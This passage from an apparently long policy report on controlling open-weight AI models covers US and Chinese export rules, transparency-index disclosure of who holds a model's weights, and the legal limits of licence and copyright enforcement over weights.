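Commerce relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions later in July, and that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules.

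### Switching off a service and recalling a file

The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the models for their users. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights at launch, the order couldn't have reached the copies people had saved. Anthropic could also have argued that the regulations didn't cover published weights.

Users who lost access to Fable and Mythos could still get other models. The day after the order, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and promoted it as one that businesses anywhere could run on their own hardware. Sakana, a Japanese company, advertised its own model as free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser describe these launches as responses to the order. That may be true of the marketing and perhaps the timing, but Z.ai must have started training GLM-5.2 before the order.

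Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of use among its top models in 2026. The order came only in June, so it can't have caused most of that growth, but the growth does show that many customers already had a substitute they knew how to use.

### Whether remote use is an export

When someone in Toronto sends Fable a question, the answer crosses the border but the weights stay on the provider's servers. Commerce needed such an exchange to count as an export, or as a deemed export if the user was a foreigner in the United States. Harvard Law Review doubts that it does. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Fable's users see neither its weights nor its code. Commerce has also treated cloud computing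 as a service outside the export regulations.

Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, in which they send it a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse engineering. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, but the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Distillation also produces a new model with its own weights, so even if it succeeded, users wouldn't obtain Fable's weights.

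Rozenshtein considers another theory, that the model's answers are the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. But this theory fits particular answers better than a whole model, and most people were presumably asking Fable about other things. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

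Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might rely on the exclusion for widely distributed software, but that argument has a weakness too. If using Fable remotely doesn't transfer the software to anyone, it is hard to see how having many remote users would count as distributing it.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover such use. Legion Legaltech, a company that challenged the June order in court on 23 June, argued more broadly that Fable and its answers are informational materials, which a separate law on economic sanctions protects from government controls.

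### Where controls can still act

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage that a model or its user must pass through and that a government can close. Events in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of which stages might qualify.

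The most promising chokepoint is the period before release, when the developer has the only copies and the government knows whom to contact. But a control like 4E091 can't stop a public release at this point, because it lets the developer publish. Commerce would have to require a licence for publication itself. Just Security opposes export controls on open models and expects such controls to be "porous and ineffective". It would rather choose how to release each model according to its risk, a choice that also has to be made before the weights are public.

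Hosted access is another possible point of control, since the June order cut it off within hours. The effect depends on what users who lose access can get elsewhere. In July, American government evaluators judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier, according to National Law Review. If that gap is typical, cutting off a leading American model keeps its general abilities from foreign users for perhaps half a year. The delay could be longer for hacking, because British and American evaluators found that leading Chinese models lagged significantly at it.

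Governments can also restrict the chips needed to run a model. This could hinder someone serving a model as large as Kimi K3 but would hardly affect someone running Muse Glimmer. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of American chip controls failed to create a lasting gap and may have pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper, open models. Their evidence can't show how quickly China would have caught up without the controls.

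Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, gives a reason to think chip controls could encourage open release. Chinese companies with too few chips struggle to serve their users while training their next models. If they publish the weights, others can supply the hardware to run the models. Chip controls might then limit how many people can run the largest models while increasing the number of models available for download.

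All of these chokepoints also depend on where the developer is. An American rule on publication could stop Meta from releasing a model, but it couldn't stop Z.ai or Moonshot AI, which release their models from China.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

Requiring a licence to publish weights would raise a constitutional problem in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. Without them, the system could collapse after companies had come to rely on it if a court later decided that weights were speech.

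The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* that the licensing system unconstitutionally restrained speech. The decision doesn't bind later courts, because the court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did.

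The Bernstein panel reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. This argument is harder to make for weights, because nobody can learn a developer's ideas by reading a trillion numbers. In that respect, weights are closer to object code. But researchers learn from weights by examining and altering them, as the papers in the CSET sample show, and a ban on publication would restrict what they could study and discuss. A court might also give more protection to a university that releases a small model for research than to a company distributing a commercial product.

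When American courts allow officials to license speech at all, they usually require a quick decision, prompt review by a judge, and a justification from the government for any refusal. The Bernstein panel objected that the encryption rules lacked such protections. A letter like the one Anthropic received would have similar faults if Commerce used it to stop a developer from publishing weights. Anthropic's letter took effect at once, and Commerce sent it in secret without setting a general standard for models to meet.

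The Commerce Department wrote the rule that excludes published software from export controls, and it has kept an exception for some encryption programs, which remain controlled even when published. It could add another exception for certain weights, but developers would probably challenge it on free-speech grounds.

### China's position on open release

China's leader, Xi Jinping, endorsed open release in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, calling on countries to "encourage open source and openness". Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes this as unconditional support. Webster disagrees, because Xi also called for security and "controllability" in the same speech. Webster's reading seems better, especially since other parts of the government were already adding conditions. The planning ministry linked open-source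 sharing to compliance systems, and the national standards body began drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models.

China had nevertheless allowed companies to publish the weights of models as capable as Kimi K3. Webster suggests it did so partly because open models bring Chinese companies customers and attention abroad and undercut expensive American services. He doubts that officials worry much about dissidents using the models, since the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. He thinks a growing risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests is more likely to change officials' minds.

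By late July the Commerce Ministry was reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on sending weights abroad, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. They would prohibit six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

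Under China's proposed export controls, a large model would need a licence if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if it had at least two trillion weights, or if it met a test of world-leading performance, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Shivam, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the performance test refers to the world's top ten models on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would pass the size threshold regardless of its training compute. The proposal also covers important training checkpoints, source code and methods of running a model faster, so a company couldn't avoid the controls simply by withholding the final weights.

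The ministries would also prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class under its data laws, and require a licence for models trained on "important data". They would make an exception if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer met other conditions, such as ensuring that the model doesn't reproduce the important data. A company could therefore need a licence to send weights abroad even if the data never left China.

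The ministry would treat open release more leniently. In answers to reporters published in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), it promised automatic licences to companies that open-source AI technology, so they could export almost as soon as they reported the export. The controls would not cover technology that is already public. If Moonshot AI published a successor to K3, it would need a licence but should receive one automatically. If it instead sent the same weights privately to a foreign customer's data centre, it might have to wait for an ordinary licence. Like the American exclusion, this makes it easier to give weights to everyone than to one foreign customer.

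The large-model controls would not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through apps and APIs. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and it doesn't count a hosted model's answer as such a move. The US Commerce Department had taken nearly the opposite position in June.

The table compares how the two countries treat the same acts. The Chinese column describes the proposal, except for registration, which is already compulsory.

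| What the developer does | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes weights for anyone to download | Outside the regulations if the public can get and share them freely | Licence needed for restricted models, but automatic |
| Sends weights privately to a foreign customer | An export; Commerce can demand a licence by letter | Registration needed now for listed technologies; a licence later if the model is restricted |
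| Sells hosted access to foreigners | Disputed; Commerce demanded a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Outside the large-model controls |
| Leaves earlier weights in circulation | Outside the regulations once published | Outside the controls once public |

Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including exports already under way by then. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registering isn't the same as applying for a licence, and that the duty covers licensing weights for use abroad. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, an account run by the state broadcaster reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The government had an interest in publicising easy cases, but these two suggest that it wasn't then using registration to stop open releases.

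Even if approval were automatic, the ministry would learn which weights were about to leave China, and it could later make approval harder to get. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off open models, but isn't doing so. Webster notes that the government could already have stopped a release by other means. The main change may therefore be that companies now have a regular procedure to follow.

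The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue changes as a proposal. The registration requirement was in force, but Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) had warned two weeks earlier that the technologies the controls would cover and the activities companies had to register were still unsettled.

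### American limits on Chinese models

Export controls don't stop Americans from downloading Chinese weights, so restrictions on those models have to take another form. Lawfare reports that Congress, in its annual defence bill of December 2025, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. The order is narrow but relatively easy to enforce, because the Pentagon controls the computers.

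Broader measures were still under discussion in 2026. Seven senators urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models, comparing them with the Huawei equipment that the government had paid to remove from American telephone networks. After Kimi K3's launch in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* reports that officials were also considering measures that could effectively ban access to Chinese open models, and likens these measures to an earlier proposal by Senator Josh Hawley.

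The Atlantic Council asks how an American ban on Chinese models would treat an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, or a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved. A model's origin isn't always obvious. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, then Japan's largest model, with some government funding. Homeland Security Newswire reports that people who inspected its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. A ban would have to specify whether a Japanese company's derivative counts as a Chinese model.

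## How developers describe who has received the weights

A licence or export rule sets out who may receive a model's weights, but outsiders usually depend on the developer to learn who actually received them. The developer may have a list of approved applicants, a few signed contracts or no record. The Foundation Model Transparency Index lets readers compare what developers publish about recipients.

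### The Index and its test for open weights

Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and several other universities have published the Index three times, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The team writes a note for each of the 100 indicators explaining what earns the point.

The team collected public information on ten companies for the first edition. For the second, it asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. According to Wan and colleagues, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, so some information was missing from the first edition only because nobody had asked for it. In 2025 the team contacted 23 companies and scored 13.

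The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The fall may be partly because the team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), set stricter requirements for several of them. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

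The test for releasing weights also changed after the first two editions, which had an indicator called "full external model access". A developer could satisfy it by releasing weights to people outside the company. The developer could restrict who received them, for instance by geography, if it disclosed the restriction. A high-level description of who had received access was enough.

In 2025 the team replaced this with an indicator called "Open weights". Its note, reprinted in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, requires the weights to be publicly available at no cost. A developer may still restrict which outsiders get them if the restrictions are transparent, for example "via a license or some high-level description of who has been granted access".

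The new wording is stricter about public availability. Under the old test, a developer that gave its weights only to approved researchers, as Meta did with the first LLaMA, could have argued that it earned the point by describing those researchers. The same release would probably fail the 2025 test.

The new wording of the 2025 rule explicitly accepts a licence in place of a description of who has been granted access. A licence sets out who may have the weights, while the description covers who already has them. A company that excludes one country in its licence can therefore meet the rule by disclosing that exclusion, without telling the public who has received the weights.

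The Index scores each company on one flagship model. The table lists the models the team chose for 2025 and who prepared each report (Stanford CRFM, 2025), and shows whether the public can download the weights.

| Company | Model scored | Who prepared the report | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Jamba-1.6 | Company | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Index team | Yes |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Index team | Yes |
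| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Company | Yes |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | No |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Index team | No |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | No |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Index team | No |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Index team | No |
| OpenAI | o3 | Company | No |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | No |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Index team | No |

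The eight companies with closed flagship models can't meet the open-weights test, even if they have released the weights of other models. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Mixtral don't count because the team assessed both companies on closed models.

### Counting the selected recipients

A separate indicator, "Specialized access", covers outsiders who get something the public doesn't, such as early use of a model, a lower price, or weights or training checkpoints that the developer hasn't published. To earn the point, a developer, whether open or closed, must disclose whether it provides such access and how many users have it in academia, industry, non-profits and government.

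The counts need to be accurate to only one significant figure. A count of 7 stays at 7 and 66 becomes 70, but a reported 1,000 could be any number from 950 to 1,499.

IBM earned the point. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the company gave seven commercial launch partners early access to the weights of its Granite model. It also gave early checkpoints to Red Hat, a software company it owns. It gave early API access to two organisations that run public model rankings and two outside companies that test for weaknesses. After release, 66 academics and four commercial organisations received subsidised access.

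If nobody appears twice, IBM gave access to 82 people and organisations, but only eight of them, including an IBM subsidiary, received weights that the public didn't have. A developer could satisfy the indicator with just a total for each sector, which wouldn't show readers who received weights and who had only an API account. IBM went further than the indicator requires by describing each kind of access.

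IBM gave no figures for non-profits or governments, and the scorers accepted its answer. Readers have to assume that the missing figures are zero. In the team's example of a good answer, a fictional developer explicitly reports the figures that are zero.

The number of companies that receive the weights also matters less when the weights will soon be public. IBM shared the weights with its launch partners about a week before release so that they could have the model running on their platforms by launch day. A leak during that week would have spoiled the launch but hardly changed who could eventually get the model. It would be more concerning if seven companies had permanent copies of an unpublished model, even though the number of recipients would be the same.

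DeepSeek received no point. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which the Index team compiled, records only that the team found no information about specialized access. DeepSeek may have given early copies of R1 to nobody, or to several partners without disclosing it.

### Meta's 2025 report

Meta's report on Llama 4 does well on indicators about the rules for who may use the model, but badly on those about who has it. The table covers both sets of indicators.

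| Indicator | What Meta supplied | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Links to the download site and licence | 1 |
| Permitted and prohibited users | Licence and acceptable-use policy | 1 |
| Specialized access | A statement that developers get the weights if they agree to the licence | 0 |
| Regional policy variations | Nothing | 0 |
| Methods of enforcing the acceptable-use policy | Nothing | 0 |
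| Statistics on enforcement | Nothing | 0 |
| Use of the model by country | Nothing | 0 |
| Largest business users | Nothing | 0 |
| Largest government contracts | Nothing | 0 |

The scorers noted that Meta's download page for open weights was gated but did "not seem to substantially restrict access". They may well have been right, but the report doesn't give the number of applications or refusals. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether Meta refused very few applicants or refused most applicants from a particular country, which would have been a geographic restriction that didn't appear in the licence. The claim that the limits were transparent is therefore stronger for the licence than for the gate.

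The scorers noted the EU exclusion under permitted and prohibited users, along with the limit of 700 million monthly users, but didn't mention it when they awarded that point. The exclusion would still satisfy the rule on geographic restrictions because it is in a public policy.

Meta's acceptable-use policy treats the EU differently, but Meta received no credit for this on the indicator for regional policy variations. That indicator requires a company to describe how its acceptable-use policy or its rules for the model's behaviour differ between regions, with examples from several of them, or to state that there are no differences. One region may not have been enough, and Meta left the answer blank. The scorers recorded that it disclosed nothing. Someone comparing companies on this indicator alone would therefore miss one of the best-known geographic restrictions on any model.

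When asked about specialized access, Meta described the terms that apply to everyone. The scorers wanted to know whether anyone had received the model earlier, at a lower price or in a more complete form, and how many such users there were. Meta could have answered that question even though its weights were public, as IBM did.

Meta also cited the public weights in answering other questions. It told the scorers that researchers didn't need free API credits because they could get the weights, and it earned the point for disclosing its policy on credits. It also argued that any developer could measure how fast Llama 4 runs, but the scorers gave it no point because Meta had published no measurement of its own.

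Open-weight developers can't observe most uses of their models, so the team lets a company earn the point for naming its largest business users by stating that it has no access to such data. The same applies to the point for naming the most popular outside products that use its model. Meta could probably have said truthfully that it lacked this data for many downloaded copies, but it left both answers blank.

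### Four levels of disclosure

A hypothetical example shows what outsiders can learn from different kinds of disclosure. Suppose a developer shares a model's weights with 104 organisations but not with the public. The recipients are 64 university groups, 23 companies, 14 non-profits and three government agencies. The terms exclude organisations based in Country A. One of the 23 companies gave a foreign address on its application but is run from Country A, so the developer has unknowingly broken its own rule.

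If a developer publishes only its eligibility rule, outsiders can check whether the rule excludes them and whether it agrees with the licence, but not whether the developer has followed the rule or whether anyone has received the weights. Someone could apply as a test, but a single acceptance or refusal reveals little about how the developer treated other applicants.

The developer could add counts by category. These would be 60, 20, 10 and 3 after the rounding the Index allows. They add up to 93, but the true total could be anywhere from 83 to 105. Readers would learn that universities hold most of the copies and that a few governments have a copy. They could also track changes over time and roughly estimate how many organisations might leak the weights.

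The counts would not reveal the company from Country A, because the developer groups recipients by sector rather than country. Counts by country might not reveal it either, since the developer would list the company under its foreign address. Outsiders also cannot check the totals.

With a list of names, a journalist could look up the company, find that its managers work in Country A, and ask the developer to explain. Researchers could ask the universities on the list whether they have the weights. Showing that the list is complete is harder, but someone might notice if an unlisted laboratory published research using the model. The list would still not show how many people at each organisation could copy the files.

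A developer could instead give a regulator a confidential register listing each recipient's name, address, date of transfer and person responsible. If the regulator can also demand contracts and transfer records, it can look for recipients left off the register as well as ineligible ones. The public can verify very little and must trust the regulator to carry out these checks.

| Disclosure | What an outsider can verify | Who could find the ineligible company |
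|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rule | What the rule is and whom it excludes | Only the developer |
| Counts by category | Whether the published figures are consistent with one another and with earlier ones | Only the developer |
| Named recipients | Whether each listed organisation exists, is eligible and confirms that it has a copy | Anyone who investigates |
| Confidential register | Nothing directly, unless the regulator publishes its findings | The regulator |

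A developer can combine these levels. For example, it could publish the rule and the counts and give the names to a regulator. The regulator would publicly confirm that the counts match the register, and could also report how many recipients it had checked and how many were ineligible.

The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the list on the day it shares the weights. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing the file even slightly almost certainly produces a different string. An auditor could use the published hash years later to confirm that the developer hadn't altered the list, but not that the original list was complete. The developer would need to add random text to the list before computing the hash, since otherwise an outsider could test guesses about who was on it.

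A developer can't identify its recipients if they download the weights anonymously. The number of downloads is a poor measure of how many people have the weights, because one person may download a model many times and one download may supply a whole company. Even if the developer requires an account to download the weights, its list of accounts may contain false names and employers.

For a public release, the eligibility rule may be all a developer can accurately say about who has received the weights, so the Index's decision to accept a licence is reasonable. Accepting one would be much less reasonable for copies sent privately, because the developer has chosen each recipient and could at least count them.

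### Why developers withhold names

Security is the best reason to keep recipients' names private when the weights are private. Thieves could use a list of 104 holders to pick the organisation with the weakest defences. This reason mostly disappears once the public can download the weights. IBM's launch partners might have been targets during the week before release, but nobody needs to steal a Granite model from them now. A developer that releases its weights publicly could publish the names after the launch.

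For weights that stay private, a regulator could keep a confidential register of recipients instead of having the list published. It would then hold a complete record of where the copies are and would have to protect that record, as the developer must protect its own.

Publishing names can also expose individuals. Few people who request a gated model would expect the developer to publish their usernames and email addresses. A researcher with a hostile government or a disapproving employer might have good reason to keep their interest in a model private. The developer could name universities and companies instead of people, but this wouldn't protect someone who works alone or in a very small organisation.

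Counts protect people better, but the Index's rounding doesn't protect small groups. Rounding to one significant figure leaves any number below ten unchanged, so a developer with one non-profit recipient would report exactly one. If only one non-profit works on the subject, readers could guess which it is. Reporting "fewer than ten" would prevent this, but it might not earn the point.

Companies may also want to hide their customers from competitors. If a phone maker has received the weights of an unreleased model, its name on a list could reveal an unannounced product. A contract may also forbid the developer from disclosing the relationship.

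The Index allows exceptions for confidentiality elsewhere. Companies listing their largest government contracts may omit any whose existence they have agreed to keep secret. They can also earn a point on payments for training data by stating that their contracts forbid giving details. The team could adopt a similar exception for recipients of weights, under which a developer would report how many names it left out and why.

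IBM's report suggests that commercial secrecy doesn't always prevent disclosure. IBM shares models under confidentiality agreements with organisations that rank them, but it named the two that received early access, Salesforce and LMSYS. It also named Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, which it paid to test some Granite models before release, and said it had no control over their results. It didn't name the seven launch partners in its answer on early access, although companies that host a new model on launch day normally advertise that they do.

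IBM named the evaluators in response to another indicator, which requires a developer to disclose which outsiders tested its model before release, the terms of their work and any payments. Readers need the names to judge how independent the evaluators were. If IBM had written only "two industry partners", readers would not have learned who was paid or whether either company had other business with IBM.

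Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes AI companies, argues that private disclosures alone can't create the trust and accountability that public ones do. It reviewed more than 150 papers, websites and other documents for the report that makes this argument, which covers how 13 organisations document the effects of their models. The argument also applies to disclosing who has received a model's weights. If a regulator never publishes anything about a confidential register of recipients, the public can't tell whether the regulator checks it carefully or has never read it. This is a reason for regulators to publish their findings, but not necessarily every recipient's name.

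### What the law requires developers to record

Laws that took effect in 2025 and 2026 require developers to document how they distribute their models, but require little information about individual recipients. In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to record how they distribute the models and under what licence. The accompanying Code of Practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply, includes a model documentation form for this purpose.

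On the form, a provider lists the channels through which people in the EU can get the model, such as an API or an open repository, and states whether each channel gives access to the weights or only to the model's answers. The provider doesn't have to name or count the recipients. It supplies some of the information to companies that build on the model and keeps the rest in case the EU's AI Office or national authorities request it.

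The Act's open-source exemption excuses some providers from this paperwork. Outsiders lose little information about distribution as a result, since anyone can read a public licence and see where the files are. Llama 4 appears not to qualify for the exemption, but Meta's answers on the form would add little to the licence and download page it already publishes.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that deploys such a model must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions on use. A country exclusion like Meta's would probably belong in that report.

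California's definition of deployment includes making a model available to another party to use, modify or copy. A private transfer of weights to a customer therefore seems to count, and the developer would have to publish a report about the model even if the public couldn't download it. The developer would not have to name the customer. The definition excludes transfers made mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer could give weights to a testing company without publishing anything at that stage.

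Developers may redact these reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Large developers must also explain how they secure unreleased weights. But theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident under the law only if it leads to death or injury. If an approved customer leaked a model and nobody could show that the leak had hurt anyone, the developer might not have to report it to the state.

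New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of California's usual 15 days. Large developers must also file a statement about the company and its owners with a new state office. This would help officials find a model's developer, but not the organisations holding copies of the model.

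California's threshold excludes many open-weight models. Stanford CRFM reports that Llama 4 Scout uses 17 billion weights for each token and was trained on about 40 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate (6 × weights used per token × training tokens), its main training run took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, one twenty-fifth of the threshold. Llama 4 Maverick, which uses the same number of weights per token and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, took roughly half as many. Under a law like California's, Meta could have sent either model privately to any number of companies without having to publish a report.

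President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the federal government who owned and possessed the weights and how the weights were protected. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had adopted a final rule.

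Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a permanent registry in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), arguing that governments should require developers to register large models and disclose information about them. Officials could then see which models exist and who made them. To track the weights as well, the registry would need an entry for each private transfer, listing the recipient, its country, the date and whether the recipient may pass the files on.

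A developer with ten customers could keep these entries up to date with little effort, since its contracts already contain most of the information. For a public release, the registry could record only the date, the licence and the sites where the developer posted the files. A company could therefore avoid listing its recipients by releasing the weights publicly.

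## Enforcing limits on copies that have already left

A register of recipients helps a developer begin investigating when a copy of its weights is found where the terms forbid it. To stop the use, the developer also needs evidence of where the copy came from and a legal claim against its current holder.

### One copy and five holders

Suppose a developer publishes an image model behind a gate, on terms like Tencent's for HunyuanImage 3.0. Nobody may use the model in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and recipients may pass it on only outside those places and with the same terms attached. A laboratory in Boston accepts the terms, downloads the weights and posts a copy, or mirror, on a second site that has no gate. A programmer in Toronto downloads the mirror, trains the model further on product photographs and publishes this derivative under the MIT licence. A company in Singapore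 sells access to the derivative, and a London company uses that service in an app that makes pictures for online shops.

| Stage | Who could notice a breach | Who could act | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston laboratory | Its own staff, or a reader of its published work | The developer | Breach of contract |
| Mirror | Anyone who searches the site | The developer or the site | Contract, against the laboratory; the site's own rules; copyright, if the weights have any |
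| Toronto derivative | Someone who compares it with the original | The developer or the site | The site's rules; copyright, if any |
| Singapore service | A customer who tests its answers, or an employee | The developer | Copyright, if any |
| London app | A buyer, investor or lawyer who asks which model it uses | The developer, or the Singapore company under its own contract | Copyright, if any; the Singapore company's terms |

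The developer's best claim is against the laboratory, but it can see little of what the laboratory does. If the laboratory had kept the files to itself and used them for a client in Paris, the developer might never have found out. The Singapore company has to advertise, but it can rename the derivative, and it never promised the developer anything.

Users of the London app see even less. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) gives the example of a translation service that runs on a general model and is offered to customers as one feature of a larger cloud product. Lawyers are more likely than users to ask which model a product runs on. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) advises businesses to check the origin and licensing history of weights, particularly if someone has modified them or an intermediary supplied them. The London company could follow this advice and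 still miss the problem, because the derivative's page shows only the MIT licence.

Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) explains that people with copyright complaints usually prefer to sue an AI developer because it has assets and because suing one company is easier than suing everyone who used its model. A developer enforcing its own licence doesn't have this easier option, since the people it wants to stop are the users.

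### What a contract can do

A developer can sue a laboratory that accepted its terms to download the weights and then broke them, but a programmer who gets a copy elsewhere may never have agreed to those terms. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point out that intellectual property rights hold against everyone, while a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. American courts have sometimes enforced software terms against later users, but they are wary of restrictions on things that the party imposing them doesn't own.

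If the mirror had included the original licence, the developer could argue that the programmer accepted it by using the model, but courts are generally less willing to find an agreement when users didn't have to click to accept the terms. The developer would have a better argument if the programmer had asked the laboratory to post the files, because the developer might then have a claim against both of them for arranging the breach together.

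Even against the laboratory, the developer would have to show what the breach cost it. The developer gave the weights away and had no plans to sell in London, so it lost no sale there. Moonshot AI could prove a loss more easily if a large cloud company sold access to Kimi K3 without the required agreement, because it could point to the fee it would have charged. A developer enforcing a country exclusion would probably benefit more from an injunction (a court order to stop) than from money. But an injunction against the laboratory wouldn't remove the copies in Toronto and Singapore.

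Another obstacle in American law is preemption. Federal copyright law overrides some state contract claims if they would give a company something like copyright in material it doesn't own. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California rejected the social network's attempt to stop a company from copying its users' public posts on these grounds. Other courts are more willing to enforce such terms. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court upheld license terms, included in a database's packaging, that banned commercial use.

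Henderson and Lemley expect preemption to be most damaging to terms that stop people from building competing models. Terms against fraud or impersonation are more likely to survive, because they protect the public from harm and do less to control copying. Promises to pay also often survive. On this reasoning, Moonshot AI's requirement that large hosts sign a commercial agreement looks safer than Tencent's ban on improving rival models. Country exclusions are harder to classify because they don't suppress competition directly, but they do control who may copy and use the model, which is much of what copyright does.

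According to Henderson and Lemley, as of early 2025 no developer had sought damages or an injunction to enforce its terms, although people regularly broke them. Developers had suspended some accounts on their platforms, but this doesn't affect copies already downloaded. The lack of lawsuits fits Henderson and Lemley's view that the terms are legally weak, but it could also mean that developers didn't think the breaches were worth the expense of a lawsuit.

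### Whether anyone owns the weights

If copyright covered weights, developers could enforce it against people who had never agreed to a licence. The programmer in Toronto would need permission to copy the files even if nobody had shown them the licence. But Henderson and Lemley think American copyright law probably doesn't protect weights in most cases. The US Copyright Office requires a human to have exercised creative control over a work. Developers choose the data and training methods, but an automated process sets each number. Copyright also doesn't protect methods of operation, and weights are largely functional.

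The developer's best comparison is to the object code of an ordinary program, because copying that code can infringe copyright even though people can't easily read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of source code that a programmer wrote, while nobody wrote an earlier, readable version of the weights. A developer could still argue that its choices about data shaped the weights, but Henderson and Lemley consider those choices at least as remote from the weights as a user's prompt is from an AI-generated picture. They cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about Canadian and EU law.

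Developers have copyright in code their staff wrote. This helps little if the copier needs only the weights, since publicly available programs can run many models.

Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* raises the possibility that weights are also covered by a separate right the EU gives the makers of some databases. Like copyright, this right can be enforced against people who never agreed to a licence. Weights fit it awkwardly because it rewards investment in collecting existing material, while training creates new numbers. It also generally protects only makers based in the EU. If a court accepted the argument, Mistral might benefit, but Meta and Tencent, which wrote the best-known exclusions of the EU, probably would not.

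A developer may be able to rely on trade secret law, which can apply to a stranger who knows that the files came from someone who broke a duty of confidence. The law protects only what the owner has kept secret, so it is of little use once the developer has offered the weights to the public.

### *Getty Images v Stability AI*

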